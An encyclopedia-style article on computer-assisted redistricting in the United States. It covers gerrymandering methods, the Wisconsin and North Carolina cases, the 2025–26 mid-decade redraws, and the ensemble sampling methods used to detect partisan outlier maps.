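# Computer-optimized redistricting as an early case of AI-enabled power entrenchment

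## How district maps are drawn and how they can hold power in place

Computer-optimized redistricting is the use of software to draw electoral districts that serve a chosen goal, most often more seats for one party. American states normally redraw their district boundaries after the census, the federal population count held every ten years. American parties have used map-searching software for decades, and mathematicians and political scientists have used related software to expose the results in court. This history bears on the wider question of how much artificial intelligence helps people who already hold power to keep it, and what stops them.

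Voters elect each of the 435 members of the United States House of Representatives from a separate district, and they choose most state legislators the same way. The winner of a single-member district takes its only seat, whatever the margin. Votes for losing candidates don't add to a party's seats, and neither do votes for the winner beyond those needed to win. A party's share of the seats therefore depends on where the district lines run as well as on how many people vote for it.

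In most states the legislature passes a congressional map as a bill and the governor signs it, according to Voting Rights Lab's *An Emerging Trend* (2026). Some states require a supermajority, and some let the legislature act without the governor. Other states use commissions, which may be independent or political. Many also have a backstop, often a court, that takes over if the usual process produces no map. The map a state adopts is called the enacted map, to distinguish it from drafts and computer-made alternatives.

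### Blocks, precincts and rules

Mapmakers build districts from census blocks and precincts. The Census Bureau defines census blocks every ten years and counts the people in each. State and local authorities define precincts, the areas by which election officials usually report votes. A typical state has five to ten thousand precincts and several hundred thousand census blocks, according to *Recombination* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2019). District lines almost never cut through a block and usually keep precincts whole. A program stores the precincts or blocks as a network, with a point for each one and a link between neighbors. A districting plan is then a list that assigns each point to a district.

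Past election results are recorded by precinct, so a mapmaker can add up the precincts in a draft district and immediately see how its residents voted two or ten years ago. Benjamin Schneer, who teaches public policy at Harvard, said in a 2026 Harvard Kennedy School interview that abundant data on past votes and voter registration, together with recent Supreme Court decisions, allows for maps finely tuned to one party's advantage.

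Under the usual rules, districts of the same kind within a state must have equal populations, with very little deviation allowed for Congress. Each district must be contiguous, or in one connected piece. It should also be compact, without long arms or ragged edges, and keep counties and cities whole where possible. States add rules of their own. DeFord and colleagues count ten that require each state House district to sit entirely within a state Senate district. States can also decline to add any. In November 2026, Maryland voters approved an amendment confirming that no criteria in the state constitution apply to its congressional districts, according to the law professor Levitt's *All About Redistricting*.

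These rules can conflict. Becker and Solomon (2020) illustrate this in *Redistricting Algorithms* with Iowa, which builds its congressional districts out of whole counties. They measure compactness by counting the pairs of neighboring counties that a plan puts in different districts, so a lower count means a more compact map. Iowa's enacted map at the time separated 47 pairs, with district populations within 0.005 percent of equal. The most compact map possible separates only 29, but its populations are off by as much as 3.5 percent. Someone has to decide how much compactness to give up for how much equality, and an enormous number of maps satisfy any reasonable answer, which leaves a partisan mapmaker room to choose one that favors their party.

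### Packing and cracking

A gerrymander is a district map drawn to favor a party or group beyond what its number of votes and where its voters live would give it. The basic method is to pack many of the other side's voters into a few districts, which they win by far more than they need, and to "crack" the rest by spreading them too thinly across the other districts to win any.

A hypothetical state has 50 voters, 30 who support party A and 20 who support party B, divided into five districts of ten. The table shows how many voters each party has in each district, with A's number first.

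| How the lines fall | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 | District 5 | Seats for A | Seats for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's voters cracked evenly | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 5 | 0 |
| Each party's voters kept together | 10–0 | 10–0 | 10–0 | 0–10 | 0–10 | 3 | 2 |
| A's voters packed, then cracked | 9–1 | 9–1 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 2 | 3 |

The voters, their homes and their preferences are the same in every row. In the first row, A wins every seat with 60 percent of the vote. In the middle row, each party's share of seats happens to match its share of votes. In the last row, B's mapmakers have packed 18 of A's supporters into two districts and cracked the other 12 across three, so B wins a majority of seats with a minority of votes. Of A's 30 votes, 12 go to losing candidates and another 6 are surplus in districts A had already won. Only 2 of B's votes are losing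 or surplus.

Real mapmakers don't have this much freedom, because voters live in particular places, but they use the same technique. *Redistricting war accelerates winner-take-all politics straining American democracy* (Riccardi, 2026) describes how Tennessee Republicans used it on Memphis in 2026, splitting a majority-Black, Democratic district among whiter and more conservative suburban and rural areas. This cracking leaves the city's Democrats a minority in each of their new districts.

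### What entrenchment means

Entrenchment means using power already held to make that power harder to lose, even when voters turn away. A party that keeps winning because people like it is not entrenched. Schneer, speaking to the Harvard Kennedy School, gave the example of Wisconsin a few years earlier, where most voters backed one party but the other kept a large majority in the state legislature. He said that in a democracy, a party in power must have some chance of losing it.

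Redistricting is an unusually clear case of power entrenchment because officeholders choose the voters who will judge them. State legislators do this directly when they draw their own chamber's districts. When they draw congressional districts, they do it for party colleagues, who may have asked them to. Redistricting is also easy to observe, because each map has an adoption date and public boundaries, and its effect appears in the number of seats each party wins.

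A map that strengthens a party's hold on a legislature may make its incumbents' seats less safe, or the reverse. In the 50-voter state, the even crack gives A all five seats, but each of A's members wins by only two votes and would lose if two supporters switched sides. The map that keeps each party's voters together gives all five members, including B's two, seats they cannot lose, so incumbents of both parties might well prefer it. A party leader who wants to control the chamber would rather have the five narrow wins, at least in a year when opinion is steady.

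A large enough majority eases the conflict between gaining seats and protecting incumbents. Tennessee lawmakers approved a new map on May 7, 2026, which led the Memphis Democrat Steve Cohen to announce that he would not run again, the Miami Herald reported. The map also protected a sitting Republican, Andy Ogles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tennessee’s New All-GOP Map Ousts Cohen While Protecting Ogles* (2026), and Donald Trump would have carried all nine of its districts by at least 20 points in 2024. On those figures, Republicans apparently gained a seat without making any of their own members' seats competitive.

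### Searching for the best map and sampling ordinary ones

A computer program can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible district maps. Becker and Solomon give 10 ways to divide a three-by-three grid into three connected districts of equal size, 4,006 ways to divide a five-by-five grid into five, and more than 706 trillion ways to divide a nine-by-nine grid into nine. The estimate for dividing Iowa's 99 counties into four districts is about 10<sup>24</sup>, and most states build districts from pieces much smaller than counties.

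An optimizer is a program that searches possible maps for the one that scores best on a stated goal. The user has to express the goal as a number, such as the seats a party would have won under the last election's votes. The simplest method is hill climbing. The program starts from a legal map, moves one precinct across a district line, recalculates the score and keeps the change if the score went up. It repeats this until no single move raises the score, though a higher-scoring map may still exist. Programmers partly get around this by starting again from other maps or by accepting some moves that lower the score.

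Becker and Solomon conclude that no practical method is certain to find the best map for any but trivial scores. *Bringing Spatial Interaction Measures into Multi-Criteria Assessment of Redistricting Plans* (2023) explains that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A party can still benefit greatly from a map that is much better for it than the old one, even if it isn't the best possible.

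A sampler makes similar changes to a map for another purpose. It moves from one legal map to the next without using partisan data and saves maps along the way. The saved maps form an ensemble, a large set of maps generated under stated rules. Analysts call an enacted map an outlier if it favors one party more than nearly all the maps in the ensemble do. DeFord and colleagues' sampler merges two neighboring districts at each step and divides the combined area again. A run of tens of thousands of steps takes a few hours to a few days on an ordinary laptop. The conclusions an analyst can draw from it depend heavily on which maps the program tends to visit, and people choose the settings that determine this.

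A party's consultant runs an optimizer to find the most seats the party could win in a state. An expert witness runs a sampler to learn how many seats the party would win there under a typical map.

Proposals to automate redistricting date from the 1960s. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed making the process completely mechanical, to leave no room for human choice. Edward Forrest went further in 1964 and wrote that "the electronically generated map can't be anything but unbiased." Becker and Solomon, who quote both men, reply that people write a program's instructions and have to tell it what makes one plan better than another. Working optimizers date from the same decade. DeFord and colleagues describe one by Stuart Nagel that traded areas between districts to improve a map. Its users were to run the same data cards several times in different random orders. By 2019, three years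 before the release of ChatGPT, experts had used samplers, which generate many possible maps for comparison, in lawsuits in at least five states.

Optimizers and samplers are also much narrower than the language models behind ChatGPT and its successors. They only reassign precincts and calculate scores, while a language model will attempt almost any task that a user can describe in words, including writing a redistricting program.

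### The redraws of 2025 and 2026

Mid-decade redraws of congressional maps used to be rare, and legislatures seldom initiated them. *Redistricting Tracker* (Linderman, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center count of 40 such redraws between 1970 and August 2025, of which courts ordered or imposed 36. Before 2025, only Texas, in 2003, and Georgia, in 2005, had voluntarily redrawn their maps for partisan advantage.

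That changed in July 2025, when President Trump urged Republicans to redraw House districts before the 2026 midterm elections. Texas redrew its map first, California's Democrats responded by redrawing theirs, and other states followed. Several Southern states joined after April 2026, when the Supreme Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection of districts with large minority populations.

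The seat figures below are what each map's backers hoped for or what observers thought possible. They come mainly from ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026). Several of the dates come from Cameron's *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (2026). The last column follows ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026).

| Date | State | Who drew or adopted the map | Aim | In force in November 2026? |
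|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 29, 2025 | Texas | Republican legislature and governor | Five more Republican seats | Yes |
| Sept. 28, 2025 | Missouri | Republican legislature and governor | One more Republican seat, around Kansas City | No |
| Oct. 22, 2025 | North Carolina | Republican legislature | One more Republican seat | Yes |
| Oct. 31, 2025 | Ohio | Bipartisan commission with a Republican majority | A required redraw; better Republican chances in two seats | Yes |
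| Nov. 4, 2025 | California | Democratic legislature, with voters' approval | Five more Democratic seats | Yes |
| Nov. 10, 2025 | Utah | State judge, who chose a map the plaintiffs had submitted | Replacement of an unlawful map; one Democratic-leaning seat in Salt Lake City | Yes |
| Apr. 21, 2026 | Virginia | Democratic legislature, with voters' approval | Up to four more Democratic seats | No |
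| May 4, 2026 | Florida | Republican legislature and governor | Four more Republican seats | Yes |
| May 7, 2026 | Tennessee | Republican legislature and governor | One more Republican seat, in Memphis | Yes |
| May 29, 2026 | Louisiana | Republican legislature | One more Republican seat | Yes |
| June 2, 2026 | Alabama | Republican legislature, in 2023; the U.S. Supreme Court cleared its use in 2026 | One more Republican seat | Yes |

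Missouri used its new map in the August primary but returned to the 2022 map for the general election. Opponents had petitioned for a referendum on the new map, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on September 25 that the old lines applied. Voters rejected the new map on November 3. Virginia's voters approved their new map in April, but the state supreme court threw out the underlying constitutional amendment on May 8, before any election used the map.

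The Supreme Court let Alabama return to a map the state had passed three years earlier, in which one of seven districts has a Black majority (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Alabama to use congressional map favoring Republicans*). Louisiana redrew its map so late that its House races on November 3 were open primaries, with candidates of every party on one ballot (Gallinaro, 2026, *Louisiana voters face new challenges*).

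Published counts disagree because of these oddities. Linderman counts the ten states that adopted new maps, which include Missouri and Virginia but not Alabama. ABC News counted nine in September, the states that actually voted under changed lines. Levitt counts only five that redrew without a court order: California, Florida, North Carolina, Tennessee and Texas.

The Associated Press estimated that about one in ten potential voters nationwide were in a different congressional district in November 2026 than two years earlier. In June, Republicans had hoped to gain as many as 16 seats from new districts in eight states, and Democrats had hoped to gain six from two states. Missouri's return to its old map cut the Republican figure to 15 and the party's possible net gain to nine. That gain depended on the new districts voting as their designers intended, but Cameron reported that most of the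 districts Republicans had targeted did not do so in November.

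## The view that better optimizers entrench those who draw the maps

Republicans gained little from their new districts in November 2026, which counts against the view that mapping software entrenches whoever controls it. The evidence for that view is mostly older. The two best-documented cases are the maps Republicans drew for the Wisconsin legislature in 2011 and for North Carolina's seats in Congress in 2016. Both maps worked as planned at the next election, and lawsuits later made public the mapmakers' spreadsheets, notes and testimony.

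The argument has four premises:

- Mapmakers have increasingly fine data on how each neighborhood votes.
- Software has made it cheap to draw and compare many maps.
- Mapmakers can test each draft against bad years for their party and choose one that holds up.
- The legislators who win under a map go on to draw the next one.

If all four are true, a party that controls mapmaking once can stay in power with less support than it needed to get there, and better software lowers the amount it needs. Justice Elena Kagan made a similar argument in her dissent from *Rucho v. Common Cause*, the 2019 decision that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering.

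### From neutral machines to party tools

Many states once left their district lines unchanged for decades. Tennessee had not reapportioned its legislature since 1901, and a county of 2,340 people had as many representatives as a county of 25,316. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could hear complaints about such differences, and in 1964 it required districts of roughly equal population. The historian Alma Steingart explains in *Law, computing and redistricting in the 1960s* that these rulings gave computers a use in redistricting by setting a numerical target.

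William Vickrey's 1961 mechanical procedure for drawing districts existed only on paper. James Weaver and Sidney Hess, colleagues at a Delaware chemical company, published one of the first working redistricting programs in 1963. Weaver lived in a city district with 35 times as many people as the state's smallest farming district. He reasoned that computers "can't introduce politics if no party affiliation is in their memories."

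Their program started with a guess at where each district's center should be. It assigned every area to a center so as to keep people as close as possible, overall, to the center of their district. It then moved each center to the middle of its new population and repeated these steps until the districts stopped changing. Hess had noticed that companies solve a similar problem when deciding which warehouse should supply which customers. He and Weaver meant the program for courts that had struck down a map and wanted to replace it without seeming to favor a party.

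Two years later the political scientist Stuart Nagel added past votes to the data. He expected politicians to reject any map whose effect on their own seats they couldn't predict. His hill-climbing program could look for a compromise between the parties, or the user could have it favor one by reducing that party's average margin in the districts it won, which spreads its votes over more victories. So by 1965 an optimizer could produce gerrymanders, though these early programs had little success with legislatures.

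Requiring equal populations only weakly restrained mapmakers. Chandler Stevens, an independent member of the Massachusetts House, built a program that displayed districts on a television screen. He told a legislative committee that the program could get within 1 percent of equal populations, and that very different maps would meet that standard. The committee adopted the 1 percent standard and then considered only maps among the least compact. In 1969 Justice John Marshall Harlan warned in a dissent that computers could produce districts that "totally frustrate the popular will" while keeping populations equal. Weaver himself said in the 1980s that the political parties had taken over and were using computers to gerrymander as they pleased.

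For years, states used computers in redistricting mostly for arithmetic. About half the states used them after the 1980 census, generally to add up population and voting figures for districts that people had drawn by hand, according to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections. Every state used them in the 1990 round, after powerful desktop computers became affordable, and almost every state had software that displayed the data on a map. *The Tools of Redistricting*, a North Carolina Center for Public Policy Research article written before the 1991 redraw and put online in 2017, quotes Gerry Cohen, a legislative staff member, on the expected gain in speed. In the early 1980s, he and his colleagues took a full day to make one map, coloring in districts on the floor late at night. He expected the new system to produce one every half hour.

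Once both parties had mapping software, a party needed control of the legislature to gain an advantage from it. In 2010 the Republican State Leadership Committee, a national group, ran the Redistricting Majority Project, or REDMAP, to elect Republicans to state legislatures before the redraw that followed that year's census. The committee's stated purpose was to keep a Republican "stronghold" in the U.S. House for the next decade. That November, Republicans won both chambers of the North Carolina legislature for the first time in more than a century. In Wisconsin they won both chambers and the governorship, the first time in decades that one party had held all three after a census.

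### Wisconsin, 2011

Federal judges had drawn Wisconsin's legislative maps after the 1990 and 2000 censuses because a divided government couldn't agree on one. In 2011 Republicans could pass their own. Their two leaders hired a law firm, and Tad Ottman and Adam Foltz, aides to the leaders, worked with Joseph Handrick, a consultant, in a room at the firm's offices that they called the map room. The fullest account of what they did is *Whitford v. Gill* (2016), in which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ruled on a suit by twelve Democratic voters.

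Their software, autoBound, was a drawing tool rather than an optimizer. Ottman compared it to coloring by number. The user circled wards on the screen and clicked to add them to a district, and the program updated the district's population and other totals.

One of those totals was a partisan score that the three men had built from every statewide race between 2004 and 2010. They checked it with Ronald Keith Gaddie, a political scientist at the University of Oklahoma, who had made a regression model to estimate how each area would vote in an Assembly race with no incumbent. Gaddie told them that their simpler score was "an almost perfect proxy" for the vote in such races. Bad data from the 2006 governor's race made some places look more Republican than they were, but the score still tracked Gaddie's model closely.

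The drafters then made at least eight statewide maps and gave some of them names such as "Assertive" and "Aggressive." They produced a spreadsheet for each map showing the expected results in the Assembly's 99 districts.

| Map | Seats Republicans expected to win | Safe or leaning Republican | Swing | Safe or leaning Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing map, drawn by judges | 49 | 40 | 19 | 40 |
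| "Joe's Basemap Basic" | 52 | 45 | 14 | 40 |
| "Joe's Basemap Assertive" | 56 | 49 | 12 | 38 |
| "Team Map," close to the final version | 59 | 52 | 10 | 37 |

The number of Democratic seats barely changed from one draft to the next. Most of the Republican gain came from swing districts, where a shift in public opinion would normally change the winner.

In June the drafters showed Republican leaders three or four versions of each region, with partisan scores. The leaders picked their preferred versions, which the drafters combined into the Team Map. One spreadsheet listed twenty Republican members as "donors to the team." All had scores above 55 percent, and the judges read the list to mean that they could spare some of their voters for weaker colleagues. The party had put winning more seats ahead of its members' interest in the safest possible ones.

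Gaddie also tested how the completed maps would perform in good and bad elections by shifting the vote in every district by the same number of points and counting the seats each party would win. For the Team Map, he found that Republicans would hold 54 seats with 48 percent of the statewide vote and a bare majority of 50 with 47 percent. Democrats would need about 54 percent to take control, which was as much as they had won in any election since 1992. Ottman's notes for a meeting of Republican legislators read, "The maps we pass will determine who's here 10 years from now."

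In 2012 Republicans won 48.6 percent of the two-party vote and 60 of the 99 seats. That was four to six more seats than Gaddie had predicted, based on the table in the judges' ruling, which lists 54 seats at 48 percent of the vote and 56 at 49 percent. The judges wrote that the difference was ten. In 2014 Republicans won 52 percent and 63 seats, one fewer than his prediction. In 2018 Democrats won every statewide office on the ballot and about 53 percent of the Assembly vote, yet Republicans again took 63 seats. The 53 percent is somewhat inflated because Republicans left more seats uncontested than Democrats did, but a party that loses every statewide race and keeps almost two-thirds of a chamber fits most definitions of entrenchment.

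This is the best available evidence that mapmakers can test a map against bad years and produce one that holds up in them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Whitford v. Gill* reports that the twelve voters won at trial in 2016, but the Supreme Court set that judgment aside, and the case closed in August 2019. The map stayed in use until the end of the decade.

Wisconsin's 2011 map also influenced the next one. After the 2020 census, the Republican legislature and the Democratic governor, Tony Evers, couldn't agree on new districts, so the state supreme court had to choose. Its conservative majority decided to change the 2011 lines as little as possible, and in 2022 the court adopted the legislature's map. In April 2023, voters elected a new justice who gave the court a liberal majority. That December, in *Clarke v. Wisconsin Elections Commission*, the court struck down the map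 by four votes to three because many districts included detached pieces of territory, which violated the state constitution's requirement that districts be contiguous. Under a new map, Republicans won 54 Assembly seats in 2024. They had kept a large majority for twelve years, and lost most of their margin after a court election that district lines couldn't affect because it was statewide.

### North Carolina, 2016

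North Carolina Republicans relied on one consultant, Thomas Hofeller, a former redistricting coordinator for the Republican National Committee. He drew the state's congressional map in 2011 while he was on REDMAP's redistricting team. Republican candidates won nine of the thirteen seats with 49 percent of the vote in 2012, and ten with 54 percent in 2014. On February 5, 2016, a federal court struck down two of the districts as racial gerrymanders and gave lawmakers two weeks to replace the map. In *Common Cause v. Rucho*, Judge James Wynn (2018) describes day by day how they drew the new one.

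Hofeller began drawing a new map on his personal computer before he had any instructions. On February 9, David Lewis and Robert Rucho, the legislators in charge, came to his house and told him to cure the racial gerrymander, change as few lines as he could, and keep the delegation at ten Republicans and three Democrats.

Hofeller scored every census block using seven statewide races between 2008 and 2014. He colored the counties and precincts on his screen by how they were likely to vote, and used the colors to decide which district to put them in and where to split them. He testified that it hardly mattered which races he chose, because a strongly Democratic precinct in one election would probably be strongly Democratic in the next. Lewis checked the drafts against one race, the close 2014 U.S. Senate contest. By February 13 they had a nearly final map.

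The public process began only then. The legislature held a hearing on February 15, and the redistricting committee met for the first time the next day. On party-line votes, it adopted a rule that the map should preserve the ten-to-three split. When a Democratic senator called this unfair, Lewis replied that he proposed ten Republicans and three Democrats because he did not believe an eleven-to-two map was possible. The same day, Hofeller signed his contract and copied the finished map onto a legislative computer. Lewis later told the House, "I think electing Republicans is better than electing Democrats." Both chambers had approved the map by February 19, with one small change.

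Republican candidates won 53 percent of the vote that November and ten of the thirteen seats, the ten that Hofeller and the legislators had intended them to win. The districts were more compact on average than those of 2011, so their shapes showed little sign of this intent.

North Carolina is better evidence than Wisconsin that mapmakers can work quickly, since Hofeller needed about a week and the Wisconsin drafters worked from April to June. Both cases support the premise about data, although old election results were enough because most places vote much as they did before. We can learn little from the 2016 election about how the new map would perform in a bad year for Republicans, because they won the popular vote. We can learn more from the 2012 result under Hofeller's earlier map.

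The case also supports the premise that winners draw the next map, although congressional districts don't elect the state legislators who draw them. The legislators of 2016 had won their seats under a separate map, which a federal court soon found to be a racial gerrymander as well. They used those seats to preserve a congressional majority that had also come from unlawful districts. They didn't need the governor's signature, because North Carolina's governor can't veto redistricting plans. Wisconsin's governor can, which is how Evers could force the dispute into court. The dissenting judge in *Whitford* argued in 2016 that a party can't fully entrench itself through the Assembly while voters can still elect a governor who blocks its laws. The majority answered that a veto lets the other party stop bills but not pass its own.

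### Gerrymanders by formula

People drew the lines in both of these cases. In a Georgetown law journal article, *The Rise of the Hal-mander*, Harry Levin (2023) considers what would happen if a legislature adopted an algorithm and let it draw the map. Levin argues that politicians could use such an algorithm to hide a gerrymander, and calls the result a "Hal-mander" after HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

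His main concern is that intent would be harder to prove. State courts that forbid partisan gerrymanders usually look for signs of intent, either in what legislators say or in a map that is an outlier. A legislature that adopted a neutral-looking formula and kept quiet about its motives would leave less evidence. Judges might also be less suspicious of the formula, since experiments have found that people often trust advice more when they think it comes from an algorithm.

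Levin expects other limits to loosen too. Courts might tolerate larger population differences between districts if a formula produced them. A program with no racial data could still sort voters by race if it used data that correlates with race. Scholars have proposed nearly a hundred measures of compactness, so a legislature could choose its map first and then a measure on which that map does well. Even if the parties agreed on a neutral algorithm, they could fight over the census figures that go into it. Mexico has used an algorithm to draft its districts since 1996, and officials have kept adjusting the algorithm, even when the election law stayed the same.

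Levin's main American example is again North Carolina. In 2019 a state court struck down the state's legislative districts, and Republicans based the replacements on computer-generated maps by Jowei Chen, a political scientist who had testified against them. They ranked Chen's maps by traditional criteria, picked one of the top five with a lottery machine and made small changes, partly to keep incumbents out of each other's districts. The plaintiffs calculated that the resulting state House map had fewer Democratic-leaning seats than about 95 percent of the simulated ones, but the court accepted it. Levin suggests that it may be the country's first gerrymander by algorithm. However, a map drawn at random from the whole simulated set would lean that far about one time in twenty, and the ranking or the later changes could also have caused the tilt. Levin doesn't separate these explanations.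 His argument that automation can preserve gerrymandering rests more on how judges are likely to reason than on this map.

### Who made the choices

Levin also argues that a legislature may lawfully let an algorithm draw districts, because people would still choose the method, data and criteria, and could drop the program if they disliked its map. This human control is also the main objection to blaming software for entrenchment. Lewis and Rucho set the goal of ten seats. In Wisconsin, three men drew the drafts by hand, and party leaders chose the more aggressive options. The legislature also saved months by passing a law that let it draw districts before cities and towns had drawn their wards. American politicians were already gerrymandering without computers in the 1700s.

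Micah Altman and Michael McDonald, who have studied redistricting and worked on it as consultants, report in Campaigns & Elections' *The Dawn of Do-It-Yourself Redistricting* that computers let states make plans faster and more cheaply but did not substantially change their content. Districts became slightly more compact and more competitive, perhaps because politicians could now gerrymander with neater shapes and fewer wasted votes. "Computers don't gerrymander, people do," they write, and politicians know how to draw a favorable district without a computer.

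This argument is convincing about motive but less convincing about durability. Someone with crayons can tell which precincts to pack, but a computer makes it far more practical to calculate, for draft after draft, how 99 districts would behave at every level of support from 40 to 60 percent. In Wisconsin, those calculations helped leaders see how little support their majority would need. Neither case shows how much worse the same people would have done without software, so it is uncertain how much the software contributed. The cases also don't show what a true optimizer would have added. Lewis only believed that an eleventh seat was out of reach, and a program that searched millions of maps might have proved him right or found a map that won it.

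## The view that the same computing exposes rigged maps

The Wisconsin and North Carolina mapmakers left records of what they wanted, but those records don't show how many seats Republicans would have won under ordinary maps. Without that number, nobody can say how much of the Republican advantage came from the district lines. Researchers including the mathematicians Moon Duchin and Jonathan Mattingly and the political scientists Kosuke Imai and Jowei Chen have used computers to estimate it. They argue that nobody can call a map unfair without knowing what fair maps of the same place would look like.

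In 2012, Democratic candidates for Congress won 50.2 percent of Pennsylvania's vote but only five of its 18 seats. Either a gerrymander or geography could produce that result. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016) point out in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* that Democrats often live close together in cities, so a mapmaker with no partisan purpose can pack them into a few districts by accident. Because this clustering varies by state, the same lopsided result could be deliberate in one state and natural in another. Comparing a map with other maps of the same state avoids this problem, because the same voters live in the same places in all of them.

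Imai and his colleagues in the ALARM Project, which uses computers to study redistricting, also offer free software that can generate thousands of comparison maps, according to the Center for Political Studies' *How this U-M professor is using AI to fight political inequality* (2026). A group with no power over redistricting can therefore check a map that a party's consultant drew.

### From precincts to a baseline

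An analyst first builds the network of precincts, which takes some judgment because precincts can have detached pieces or face each other across water.

The analyst then turns the state's rules into code. Some rules become firm limits, such as requiring district populations to be within 1 percent of equal. The law requires congressional districts to be closer to equal than that, but a mapmaker can usually remove the remaining difference by splitting a few precincts, without changing much else. Other rules become preferences. The analyst gives each map a penalty score, J, that rises with each thing the state wants to avoid, such as a divided county. Some programs are then designed to visit each map with a probability proportional to e<sup>−J</sup>, so one extra point of penalty makes a map about 2.7 times less likely.

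The analyst uses votes only after the sampler has produced the ensemble. For each map, the analyst counts the seats each party would have won with the votes from a past election, then repeats the count with other elections so that one unusual candidate doesn't skew the result. The spread of seat counts is the baseline for judging the enacted map. If the enacted map is an outlier, the state's geography and the rules in the program don't explain the favored party's advantage.

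### Flips, trees and cycles

Early samplers moved one precinct at a time across a district line and kept the change if the map was still legal. Each move took little computing, but the map as a whole changed slowly.

In their 2019 paper, DeFord and colleagues tested flips on a 100-by-100 grid of squares, initially divided into ten vertical stripes. They gave one party 40 percent of the squares. In one version, the party held the leftmost 40 columns and so won four whole stripes. In the other, it held the top 40 rows and so was a minority in every stripe. Turning the grid on its side converts one version into the other, so a representative sample of maps should give the same result for both. After a million flips, nearly all the maps still gave the party four seats in the first version and none in the second. Even a billion flips were too few to produce a representative sample on a 70-by-70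 grid.

Flips also tend to produce maps with long, winding districts. There are far more ways to draw these than tidy ones, so if a program treats all connected maps equally, nearly all the maps it produces will have winding districts.

Recombination, or ReCom, is the alternative that DeFord, Duchin and Solomon proposed. It redraws two whole districts in each step:

1. The program picks two neighboring districts and merges them.
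2. It draws a random spanning tree of the merged area, which is a set of links that connects all the precincts without forming any loops.
3. It looks for a link whose removal would leave two pieces with nearly equal populations. If the tree has no such link, the program draws another tree.
4. It removes the link, and the two pieces become the new districts.

Removing one link from a tree leaves two connected pieces, so both new districts are contiguous. In the grid experiment, 10,000 ReCom steps gave the party three, four or five seats in both versions.

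Using spanning trees also makes compact districts more likely. Four precincts in a square have four spanning trees, while four in a row have only one. The difference is far greater in larger districts, so ReCom rarely produces districts with long arms. This suits most states' rules, but nobody knows exactly how much more often ReCom produces one map than another.

Sequential Monte Carlo, which Cory McCartan and Imai introduced, builds maps from scratch. The program starts with many undivided copies of the state and uses random trees to split one district off each. It then duplicates some of the partly finished maps and discards others to bring the set closer to the intended mix. It repeats these steps until every map is complete. Many finished maps can descend from the same partial one. Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay note in *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles* (2025) that earlier researchers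 found problematic levels of repetition, with many maps in an ensemble sharing a large portion of their districts.

DeFord, Herschlag and Mattingly (2025), in *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting*, describe a sampler that gives the analyst more control. Their program keeps a spanning tree for every district. To change two neighboring districts, it adds two links across their border, which creates a single loop running through both. It then removes two links from the loop so that two trees with nearly equal populations remain. A short loop moves a few precincts, and a long one can move much of a district. The program accepts the change with probability

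min(1, [w(new) × q(new → old)] / [w(old) × q(old → new)])

where w is the weight the analyst wants a map to have and q is the chance of proposing a move in that direction. This correction, the Metropolis–Hastings rule, makes the program visit maps in proportion to their weights in the long run. With ReCom, the values of q are too hard to calculate.

### A test that needs no representative sample

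Analysts rarely have proof that a sampler has run long enough to give representative maps. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden found a way to test an enacted map without such proof. Their test works with any reversible chain, which is a random walk that, in the long run, is as likely to pass through a series of maps in one order as in the reverse. ReCom isn't reversible, but a chain of flips can be, and a later version of ReCom, called Reversible ReCom, is.

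The analyst chooses a score, starts the walk at the enacted map and runs it for a fixed number of steps. If the enacted map were a random draw from the chain's long-run distribution, its score would be among the most extreme fraction ε of scores along the walk with probability at most √(2ε). For a map in the most extreme one-millionth, this bound is about 0.0014, or roughly one chance in 700.

The proof is short for a map that is the single most extreme on its walk. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn map is more extreme than every other map on a walk of k steps from it. The part of such a walk after any given position is an ordinary random walk from the map there. Because the chain is reversible, so is the part before it, read backward. The map at that position is therefore the most extreme in both directions with probability at least p<sup>2</sup>. The walk contains k + 1 maps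 and only one can be the most extreme, so (k + 1)p<sup>2</sup> is at most 1, and p is at most 1/√(k + 1). Extending the argument from the single most extreme map to the most extreme fraction ε introduces the factor of 2.

Chikina and colleagues applied the test to Pennsylvania's congressional map, using more than a trillion flips for each of four definitions of compactness. They scored maps in two ways, by the gap between the median and mean Democratic share across districts and by the variance of that share. The eight probabilities ranged from about 4 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million.

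This is strong evidence that the map was unusual, but the test can't estimate how many seats a typical Pennsylvania map would give each party, because several districts were still close to where they had started even after a trillion flips. The test also rules out only random selection, and no legislature picks its map at random. The link to partisanship depends on the score, and a high variance can be a sign of packing by either party.

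### Ohio's three maps

A representative ensemble can show how many seats each party would typically win. Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou (2026), in *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio*, used Cycle Walk to build one for the three congressional maps that Ohio adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2025. The state supreme court ruled against the first two, although Ohio still used the 2022 map in two elections. The state's redistricting commission adopted the third unanimously. Herschlag and colleagues concluded that it was apparently designed to elect ten Republicans and five Democrats, but in November 2026 Ohio elected seven Republicans and eight Democrats. Either the map was fair enough for seats to shift with votes, or an unusually large swing overcame a gerrymander.

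Ohio's constitution makes its maps hard to sample. Sixty-five of the 88 counties must stay whole, two districts usually can't share parts of more than one county, and several large cities have some protection against being split. Herschlag and colleagues found that earlier ensembles fell short. The ALARM Project made its Ohio ensemble by sequential Monte Carlo before the state had published any of the three maps, so the ensemble couldn't reflect the choices the mapmakers later made. Its method of discouraging splits also didn't keep large parts of some cities together. Tapp and colleagues had included Ohio in a study of how ReCom's settings affect its results, but hadn't tried to match the state's policy. Geoffrey Wise and Kalyn Rossiter had studied Ohio's rules against splitting cities and counties, but their random maps didn't come from a known distribution.

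Herschlag and colleagues first tried an older method related to ReCom, with all of Ohio's rules as firm limits. Runs that started from different maps kept giving different results, a sign that their samples weren't representative. With Cycle Walk, they treated the county rules as preferences while the program ran and afterward kept only the maps that met them. Fewer than 1% of maps in the main ensemble did.

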